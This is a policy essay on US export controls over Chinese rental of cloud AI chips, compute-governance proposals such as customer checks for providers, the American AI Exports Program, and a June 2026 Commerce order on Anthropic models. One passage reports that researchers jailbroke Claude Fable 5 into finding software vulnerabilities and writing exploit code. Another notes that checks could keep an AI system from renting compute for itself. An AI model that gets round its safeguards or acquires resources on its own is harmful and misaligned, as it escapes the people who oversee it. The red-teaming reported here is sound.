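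The contracts show who the army buys from, but not whether rented chips trained anything it bought. The signatories also cite a US official who said that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. They do not trace any particular model from a rented cluster to a military user. That may only be because such tracing is hard, but it means the military argument depends on what Chinese firms could pass on to the military.

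The commercial argument does not depend on any link to the army. A Tencent executive has said that a chip shortage is the company's most severe problem in developing AI. IAPS calculates that rented chips could add about 60 per cent to China's supply of advanced computing power in 2026, though this figure depends on a disputed count of the rentals. Supporters of controls fear that Chinese developers will use this capacity to match American models sooner and more cheaply, then take customers from the companies that paid for the original research.

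### What a renter does not get

The consistency argument assumes that renting a chip is about as dangerous as owning one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave reasons to doubt this three years before BIS issued its rule. Once a chip reaches China, its owner can combine it with others into a large cluster, and the US government cannot recall it or see how it is used. A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out and can cut a customer off.

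Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to cost American firms business and push China towards its own suppliers. They recommended a licence requirement only for companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, and only above a high threshold of computing power. The November rule goes well beyond this, since it applies to Chinese companies in general and starts at about 758 H100s.

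Some military uses also require physical possession of the chips. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples, though rented chips are good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence.

For training, however, a provider's power to cut off a customer is less useful than it seems, because a developer can download the finished model and keep it. If the provider discovers a month later who the customer was, switching off the machines won't affect that model. Renting out computing power is much safer than selling chips if the provider knows its customers from the start, but the advantage is slight if a shell company can rent a cluster for three months before anyone finds out who owns it.

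Washington could make its two policies consistent either by extending the sales ban to rentals or by relaxing the sales ban. BIS now considers licences for some chip sales to China, and a Chinese company allowed to buy a chip under licence could cite the same principle to ask for the right to rent it. The new rule is also inconsistent because it leaves out rentals inside the United States. The consistency argument is a good reason to decide how much computing power Chinese companies should have and to apply that decision to both sales and rentals, but it doesn't establish what the amount should be.

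### Rental as something to bargain with

The Trump administration has used export licences in its trade talks with Beijing. In 2025 it secured continued access to Chinese rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons, partly by suspending an expansion of its export controls. According to Tan, supporters of cloud controls think this bargaining power is shrinking because Chinese companies have less need to buy American chips if they can rent better ones in a neighbouring country. If Washington closed that route, permission to buy American chips would become more valuable, especially for chips slightly better than China's own. Even a law that BIS never used could help, because American negotiators could threaten to use it.

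Tan's main objection is that "the administration can pull this lever only once". Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will invest in replacements, and later threats will have less effect on them. "Only once" is a little too strong, because under the new rule BIS can still approve more rentals when relations improve and fewer when they worsen. But a developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips will have less reason to come back each time.

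Washington carried out part of its threat with the November rule, which took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had already complained that the rule violated understandings between the two countries, and it promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests, VOA reported. Washington can still threaten to restrict the rental of chips inside the United States, although it would probably need an act of Congress to do so.

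Bargaining over access to rented chips also conflicts with the security argument for restricting it. If the chips help China's army, Washington should not trade access to them for magnets. Doing so would imply that it will tolerate the danger in return for something it wants. Moolenaar's talk of closing loopholes suggests a permanent control, whereas a negotiator would want one that Washington can lift.

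### Why safety researchers chose computing power

The safety argument came from researchers who study how governments could supervise AI. They worry that future models might help people make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks automatically, or behave in harmful ways their developers did not expect. Regulators mostly depend on developers for information about such models, and the researchers wanted a second source.

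Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to control because people can copy it. Anyone can download a published model, and a new training method can spread in a conversation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute differs in four ways:

- It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.
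- It is excludable. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep other people from using them.
- It is quantifiable. A regulator can work out how much computing took place from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies design and manufacture advanced chips, and some steps depend on a single firm.

These properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing power towards some projects rather than others, and enforce rules. The paper's 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, differed widely over which of these powers governments should use.

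All four properties describe chips, and some apply to cloud services better than others. Quantity and exclusion apply well, because providers meter each customer's use and can cut it off. Detection applies only partly, because a data centre is easy to find but its customers' work is not. Concentration is also weaker, so a developer that one provider turns away can try another. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues describe the market for renting out compute as significantly concentrated, but less so than chip design or manufacturing.

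### A customer check for frontier developers

Egan and Heim proposed that US providers identify every customer whose computing passes a threshold, much as banks identify their account holders. They suggested initially setting the threshold at about the total number of arithmetic operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They estimated that this training cost about $50 million, so the check would have applied to only a handful of customers.

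The provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give the provider time to complete the check. If a customer reached the threshold without passing, the provider would end the customer's access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing than a frontier developer or far more. Anyone who wants thousands of connected chips also has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would usually know about a large project before it began.

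The running total is an imperfect guide to the size of a model. Developers run many experiments before and during the main training run, and Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times as much computing as the final model required. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training a model that needs that much computing. This matters little if crossing it only triggers an identity check, but it would matter more if customers needed a permit.

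To check a customer, the provider would collect proof that the company exists, the names of its directors, and identity details for anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 per cent. It would compare these with government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was subletting the machines.

Most of this information would stay with the provider. The provider would report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer fitted a high-risk profile, for example by being on a sanctions list, having no clear source of money, or asking for far more computing power than leading models typically use. The department could then order the provider to pause or end the customer's service. Egan and Heim add that requiring a real legal entity behind each account would make it harder for an AI system to rent computers for itself.

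Egan and Heim model the scheme on bank regulation, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce American banks' duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to split their training runs in the same way.

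### Four roles for a provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the customer check part of a larger scheme in which a provider acts as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They see an advantage in working through providers because each serves several AI developers and can identify the few customers large enough to be of concern.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting a model to the government at 10²⁶ training operations. Training a model at that threshold would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B.

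As a securer, the provider guards the building, updates the software built into the hardware, and keeps each customer's machines separate. This work begins before the developer arrives and continues for as long as the model is on the provider's machines. It requires almost no information about the customer. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic criminals, but not state hackers. They want stricter standards for data centres that hold frontier models, though the developer would still be responsible for its own staff and passwords.

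As record keepers, providers store each customer's identity, the chips it used and the hours it used them, starting when the customer opens an account. They already collect most of this for billing. They would normally hand over a customer's records only when the law required it, for example if investigators needed to find out who had trained a model that caused an accident. They could also give the government anonymous totals, which would show how much computing AI developers were using without identifying any of them.

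As a verifier, a cloud provider would confirm a developer's identity and ownership before providing the chips, then compare the developer's declared plans with its actual use. If the developer said it was training several small models, each below the reporting level, the provider could check this against the chip-hours, electricity use and traffic between machines, and refer any mismatch to the regulator. These measurements do not require access to the developer's code or data, although checking more detailed claims, such as what data the developer used for training, currently does.

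As an enforcer, the provider refuses, slows or stops the service. It could hold back the 32,000 chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or halt the run when it reached the permit's limit. It could act on its own checks or on an order from an authority with other evidence. The provider can easily close an account, but to stop one dangerous model without interrupting the customer's other work, it would currently have to look at the customer's code or data.

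The security and record-keeping roles extend what providers already do for commercial reasons. Verification and enforcement would be more demanding because providers would have to judge their own customers on the government's behalf. Most of the objections concern these two roles.

### What governments have adopted

Biden's order came closest to putting the scheme into practice. It required developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests, owners of very large clusters to report their locations, and providers to report foreign customers who trained frontier models. Heim and colleagues pointed out at the time that the order did not explain how anyone would verify the developers' reports. The order also did not let the government make a provider stop a training run merely because the model might later prove dangerous. Trump revoked the order, and the proposed checks on foreign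 customers apparently went no further.

The Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have imposed some security conditions as well. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes permits that would have let approved operators build data centres abroad without separate licences if they complied with restrictions and reported to BIS. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but not on cloud providers.

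Customer checks have advanced mainly as a way to restrict China. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would treat supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a red flag, a warning sign that the supplier has to investigate. It was concerned about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule went further, with ownership checks on the customers of foreign data centres. No general federal rule appears to make a provider in the US ask an American customer what it is training.

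Legal authority partly explains the difference. Heim and colleagues found that the president's emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners, and that the government's power to demand information from American companies does not extend to continuing checks. They concluded that a full scheme would probably need new legislation. Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act would provide the missing authority, because both concern access by foreigners.

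### Laboratories that own their chips

A rule about renting out compute would largely miss Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own their chips and account for about half of the compute that the five largest frontier developers use. It could also give other developers a reason to buy their own chips.

Egan and Heim suggested a broader definition of "compute provider" that could include companies' own use of their chips. Heim and colleagues adopted it so that a technology company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. This definition would formally cover internal use, but it would remove the main advantage of regulating through a provider, which is that someone other than the developer holds the records. Google's data-centre staff and AI researchers, for example, work for the same company, and neither group gains by reporting the other.

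Heim and colleagues accept this and suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection. Those measures might work, but they amount to ordinary regulation of AI developers. A government willing to inspect Google's laboratory could also inspect OpenAI's, and would then need the cloud provider only for supporting evidence. The case for regulating providers is therefore strongest when developers rent their compute, and when the aim is to find large customers the government does not already know about.

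### Models that need less computing

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed for a given level of ability halves every year. If training a model takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days, training an equally capable one three years later would take only 4,000 for the same period. Many more companies can afford 4,000 chips, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover their training runs.

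Heim and colleagues reply in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the best-funded developers benefit from the same improvements. As long as more computing produces better models, the few companies that use the most will have the most capable systems, so a threshold that rises with the frontier will continue to cover them.

Whether this answers the objection depends on the danger. If the danger is that the newest model will have abilities nobody has seen before, it makes sense to watch the largest training runs. But if a model becomes dangerous once it can help a beginner make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous even when that level of ability takes much less compute to reach. The threshold would then have to fall over time, and it would apply to more and more harmless projects. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly and move it in either direction,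 but a regulator concerned about both dangers would need to raise it to follow the largest runs and lower it to keep covering models that could help make weapons.

Specialised models are already a problem for compute thresholds. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which about 32 H100s could perform in 90 days. AlphaFold 2 is a valuable scientific tool, but a harmful biological model could take just as little compute to train, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers. Sastry et al. and Egan and Heim both say that governments will need other methods for such models.

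### Running a model instead of training one

Egan and Heim's proposal covered the computing that developers use to build models but not the computing they use to run them, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Someone who steals a model or downloads a published one doesn't need a training run. Users can also get better results from some models by running them for longer on each problem, so the amount of computing used in training is a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

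Heim and colleagues also covered this use. The amount of computing roughly indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, so a provider might notice if a small, unknown company began running a model on an enormous scale. But some harms require very little computing. A person who wants help with a weapon may need only one copy of a capable model for a few days, which would look like any other small account to the provider.

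The company that offers a model to the public is better placed to notice, because it can see what users ask for. This company is often the developer, which sells the model as finished software. Heim and colleagues excluded such services from their definition of a compute provider. According to IAPS, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models in June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic, which closed access in its own application. The department did not need Amazon or Google to act.

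### Providers with a stake in their customers

Banks rarely own shares in the customers whose accounts they check, but Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that reported one of these developers or stopped its training run could reduce the value of its own investment and lose one of its largest customers. Heim and colleagues warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer have such close ties.

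Some providers have the opposite motive. Google and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic and compete with it, so requiring them to check its work would give them an official reason to look closely at a rival. A provider could also use the rules as an excuse to delay a competitor's training run. Heim and colleagues note that companies in other industries face restrictions when they both run a platform and compete on it, and suggest similar limits for cloud computing.

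They also propose outside scrutiny, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and operating licences that a dishonest provider could lose. These remedies would probably work better for some of the four roles than for others. A regulator can compare a provider's records with its chip purchases and electricity bills, so a provider would struggle to hide 32,000 chips for three months. It is much harder to show that a provider should have been more suspicious of a customer's explanation. The conflict of interest is therefore a stronger argument against letting providers decide which projects are safe than against making them keep records.

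### Which rules serve which purpose

The measures below come from the November rule, the bills in Congress and the research proposals. Some would help with both aims, but most were designed for one.

| Measure | Keeping compute from rivals | Supervising dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large rentals to Chinese and other listed companies abroad (in force) | Yes | No: it ignores how safe the model is and leaves out other developers |
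| The same licences for rentals inside the United States | Yes | No, for the same reasons |
| Identity checks on all foreign customers (proposed in 2024) | Yes | Partly: it leaves out American developers |
| Identity checks on every customer above a frontier threshold | Partly: smaller Chinese projects escape | Yes, for models trained on rented chips |
| Reports on every training run above 10²⁶ operations (revoked in 2025) | Very little | Yes |
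| Power to stop a run until the developer meets safety conditions | Very little | Yes |
| Stricter security where providers hold frontier models | Yes, by preventing theft | Yes |

The thresholds also measure different things. The BIS limit applies to computing power in use at one time, while those in the safety proposals apply to the total computation used for a project. At Meta's rate, 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the BIS limit, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on the BIS limit would therefore cover customers far too small to be frontier developers, while a frontier threshold would still let a Chinese company rent a useful amount of computing power.

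A safety scheme would also need protections that export law lacks. A government able to watch and stop every large AI project could use that power to favour particular companies or silence its critics. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend public consultation, judicial review and independent oversight in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. BIS put its November rule into force before the public had commented on it, and companies have few ways to challenge it in court. Congress may accept this for trade with a rival state, but it would be harder to justify for the supervision of American companies at home.

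The two aims sometimes conflict. A provider can check a customer, record its work or stop a dangerous training run only while the customer is using the provider's machines. If Washington forces a Chinese developer off American-designed chips and the developer moves to Huawei's, it may have less computing power for a time, but no provider under US law will be able to see what it trains next. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban partly because they wanted to keep access to US cloud computing open and learn more about the risks before restricting it. Supporters of the November rule put more weight on slowing such developers down.

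## The case for keeping access open

Opponents of restriction think Washington gains more by letting foreign developers, including Chinese ones, rent American chips than by turning them away, but they disagree about why. Nvidia wants developers to keep using its products, while some foreign-policy analysts would cut off access only in an emergency. Others value what US intelligence agencies could learn about customers, or worry about the burden on ordinary businesses. These reasons lead to different policies, some of which conflict.

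### Building on American chips

Developers who rent Nvidia chips write and tune their code with CUDA, a set of software tools that Nvidia makes for its own chips. To move to Huawei's chips, they have to rewrite the parts where speed matters most and test everything again. The more code a team has written for one system, the more expensive it is to switch, an effect economists call lock-in.

Tan reports that Nvidia contends broad access to American compute locks foreign developers in. When the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, the company warned that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in Townhall that a country's choice of chips also helps determine whose software and services it adopts. He adds that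 foreign sales help American companies pay for research, so controls that shrink their market could weaken the technology they are meant to protect.

Tiahrt cites as a precedent a 1998 law that he voted for. After reports that American satellite companies may have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the arms-export rules known as ITAR. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law. Tiahrt was arguing against three other chip proposals for this year's defence bill, but the same reasoning applies to cloud rental.

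Nvidia's chips may be harder to replace than American satellite parts were. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand, although he thinks this could start to change in 2027. His comments appear in a radio report by Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*.

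The best reply is that Chinese developers do not have the final say over which chips they use. Beijing has told its technology companies to use more Chinese chips, and it can block imports or approve them only for companies that also buy domestic ones. In January 2026, Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the reopening helps Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but does not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own technology stack.

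That evidence concerns chip sales, and renting differs in two ways. First, a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia imports nothing, so Beijing cannot block the chips at customs, but the company also owns no American hardware and can leave when its contract ends. Second, renting contributes less directly to American research, because the rent goes to the data centre's operator and Nvidia earns money only when the operator buys chips. If Nvidia can sell those chips to someone else, losing the Chinese tenant costs it little.

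The lock-in argument is stronger for countries with no chip industry of their own to protect. Alibaba and Huawei already offer such countries "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-made models, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). A government that builds its services on one of these packages may keep it for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much control would cut American companies off from major foreign markets, but it still favoured a system that treated countries differently over lifting most controls.

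### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order creating a government programme based on the lock-in argument. The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American AI technology abroad, partly to make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program.

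Companies apply in groups called consortia. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group to cover five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, including chips and cloud services
- tools for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or government administration

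An American company with no foreign parent must lead each group. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from the United States. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join. Other foreign companies can, but one can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. A closed French model could therefore go into a package for France but not one for Brazil. The rule is looser for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A French open-weight model could go into either package if an American company installs, secures and supports it.

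American officials offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies. Members can get referrals to federal lenders and faster review of their export licence applications, but the department guarantees neither a loan nor a licence.

The department received 78 applications by July 2026 and chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. It announced them on 16 November. Salesforce, which leads one of them, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud software, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The department scheduled a second round to open on 30 November, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. The government helps the selected consortia with marketing,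 but they still have to find buyers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, support the program's aim but think the government has left the main strategic decisions to industry. They also describe two trade-offs. Government help makes the most difference to deals that would not happen without it, but those deals are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business case. And governments most want to buy from both American and Chinese companies in the markets where American companies most need to win. Winter-Levy and Tawil favour deals that are hard to reverse. By that test, a national data centre is preferable to a chatbot subscription, which a ministry can cancel.

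### A cut-off held in reserve

Tan also reports an argument for restraint that does not depend on winning customers' loyalty. Providers can cut off access to rented chips within minutes, so Washington could allow the rentals for now and end them if Chinese AI became more threatening. Acting early would gain little and give Chinese developers time to find replacements before a crisis. Tan thinks similar reasoning probably explains why BIS did not restrict rentals sooner.

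His example of a small gain is INF Tech, which could use its 2,300 chips in Indonesia to adapt an existing frontier model but would need far more to train a new one. Some renters are larger, such as Tencent, whose Japanese contract covered 15,000 chips.

An early cut-off could also provoke Chinese retaliation. In 2025 Washington extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms. Partly in response to this and partly because of American tariffs, China imposed sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, before the two sides agreed a one-year truce. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. Washington might accept such retaliation in an emergency but not for a marginal gain.

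The strongest objection to keeping access open is that a cut-off may become less effective while Washington waits. Suppose rented chips add 60 per cent to China's own supply, as the think tank IAPS estimated for 2026. China then rents 60 units of computing power for every 100 it has at home, so rentals make up 37.5 per cent of the total. If the domestic supply doubles and rentals stay the same, their share falls to 23 per cent, and a cut-off would do less damage even if Washington had never threatened one.

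Waiting to cut off access makes sense only if the danger from Chinese AI is likely to grow faster than China's ability to do without American chips. That ability depends on the progress of Chinese chipmaking. Chinese developers would also keep every model they had trained before a late cut-off.

### What American intelligence can see

A Chinese company that trains a model on chips rented from Amazon or Microsoft leaves records with a company that must obey US surveillance law. If it trains the model on its own chips in China, no American company has a record of the work.

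The main law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States. A special court reviews the general procedures each year but does not approve individual targets. The government can then order communications and computing companies to help. Congress has only ever passed section 702 for a few years at a time, so the power expires unless Congress renews it.

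The provider's billing records would be the easiest information to obtain, and an analyst could use them to estimate the size of a training run and when it finished. The customer's code, data and finished model would reveal much more. Providers could look at these, though they ordinarily don't, and encryption can make it harder.

Much of the computing power that Chinese companies are known to rent is in Southeast Asian data centres. An order under section 702 doesn't bind a Malaysian company with no American business. US agencies can still spy on such a company by other means, but they can't compel it to help. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States for this reason, so the developers with the most to hide may be the hardest to monitor.

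The November rule could change this, intentionally or not, because a developer that moves its work from Malaysia to Virginia to avoid the rule gives American intelligence agencies easier access to it.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the information is worth the risk, because the agencies do not publish what they collect. Tan calls it an open question. A cautious developer could run only routine work on American machines and keep its most sensitive projects at home. If the real danger is that a model will help China's armed forces, learning about the model early is useful only if Washington can do something about it.

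### The burden on ordinary business

Shops, hospitals and university laboratories also rely on cloud services, and a broad law could affect all of them. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, made this argument during the first attempt to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Its paper *AI Export Controls* also covers the ENFORCE Act, a separate bill that would have let BIS require licences to export AI systems themselves.

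The think tank warns that loose definitions could cover harmless products. Face recognition, for example, helps banks identify customers but can also help an army track people. Licence applications often go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as BIS, and the delays could slow early research. Most of this criticism concerns the ENFORCE Act rather than cloud regulation, because a company that rents out machines is not exporting an AI system.

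The American Action Forum's concern about universities applies more directly to remote access. Under existing law, a university may need a licence to share restricted technology with a foreign student, even on an American campus. The Forum expects broader controls to extend this problem to chips, models and cloud services. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act could do so, because its definition of remote access seems to cover a Chinese doctoral student in Ohio logging in to a machine in Virginia. BIS would still have to decide that such use was dangerous and write a regulation covering it.

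The November rule avoids many of these problems. It excludes data centres in the United States, exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and applies only above about 758 H100s. Renting that many chips costs about $13 million a year at $2 per chip per hour, so checking the customer adds little to the total cost.

Operators still have to check who owns small accounts, however, because the limit applies to all the Chinese and other listed customers at a data centre combined. Nvidia separately told data-centre operators in early November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

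Tan warns that such costs could lead foreign operators to choose Chinese chips instead, although Chinese suppliers now have few to export. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, raises a related objection to proposals to require security mechanisms in the chips themselves, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in a passage quoted by Townhall.

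These are good reasons to write a narrow rule, but they do not show that Washington should have no rule. The American Action Forum itself suggests restricting access to the models that many applications are built on, and possibly certain dangerous uses, while leaving low-risk commercial applications alone.

### Customers who expect a cut-off

A Chinese developer might be deciding whether to spend a year adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If it trusts its American supply, it will probably save the money and stay with Nvidia. Supporters of lock-in want this dependence, which also makes a future cut-off more powerful. If the developer expects to lose access in the next crisis, it will start adapting now, and Washington will lose both the dependence and the leverage it provides.

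But the two arguments lead to opposite decisions in that crisis. To preserve lock-in, Washington should never cut the developer off, whereas holding a cutoff in reserve is useful only if Washington is willing to use it. American negotiators also can't bargain with the threat without revealing it to Beijing, and Chinese developers will then know about it too.

Customers in friendly countries also notice when access stops. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later. An article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare attributes such reversals partly to the financial harm that export controls do to the companies that keep the United States ahead. These reversals may be worse for foreign buyers than a strict but stable rule, which they can plan around.

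The intelligence argument has a similar problem, because the more useful American cloud providers are to intelligence agencies, the less a foreign ministry or bank will want to depend on them. Businesses and negotiators also want different laws. A negotiator benefits from a broad power that BIS could use at any time, but a company planning a five-year contract needs to know when BIS will use it.

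### Promotion and control in the same month

The Trump administration adopted both policies in November 2026. Commerce named the 33 export consortia within a day of releasing the rule on remote access. When BIS announced the rule, it said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

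The two policies can work together if Washington attaches conditions to the chips it helps to sell. A week after the rule's release, Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. The deal includes customer checks and limits on remote access, and BIS will monitor compliance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

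The controls also make the export programme more attractive, because its faster licence review helps only when a licence is required. Suppliers now need one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, so a Malaysian buyer has a reason to choose a consortium whose application BIS will consider sooner.

The combination came about partly because the departments disagreed. Commerce runs the export programme, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is under criminal investigation and says its business is lawful. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect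 Access* (2026).

Nvidia's influence had also weakened. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally lobbied Trump to loosen limits on chip sales to China. Huang resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

Winter-Levy and Tawil also want customer checks in export deals, so they see selling American technology as compatible with controlling who uses it. But they urge Washington to take seriously other countries' wish to control their own technology. The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil makes that harder. It applies to a Malaysian hospital that buys a few chips for its own use as well as to a data centre full of Chinese tenants.

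## The case for not depending on American providers

Washington's power to cut off cloud customers is a danger to governments and companies outside the United States. A German ministry or a Canadian bank with no ties to the Chinese army can still lose a service because of a dispute between the US government and someone else, even an American company. This argument had few examples from AI until June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable models and everyone lost access to them.

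### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

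The jailbreak alarmed the administration, which tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Scoop*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

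This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice BIS can use to require a licence for a particular shipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about specific customers in China. This one covered everyone in the world except American citizens and lawful residents.

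### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. A Canadian engineer in Seattle may have an American address, employer and bank card. Many people also use a model without logging in to Anthropic, because their employer has built it into a sales system or a programming tool. Anthropic therefore shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer and left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every connection between their own systems and the models, including any that switch automatically to the newest model.

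The limit on foreigners may have had more to do with the available law than with a wish to favour Americans. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that export controls were the only tool Commerce could use immediately, and that they gave it no clear power to stop Americans using an American model at home. According to press reports he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone.

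Christakis also points out that nationality is a poor test of danger. The order excluded a British engineer defending a power grid but not a criminal with American citizenship.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. BIS's export regulations (the EAR) let the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used these powers to require licences for people of every nationality.

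Both powers depend on treating access to a model as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it is one. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

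Commerce could reply that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, and the EAR do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat models differently from other software.

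Mayer Brown adds that the order conflicts with the three advisory opinions that cloud companies had relied on. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

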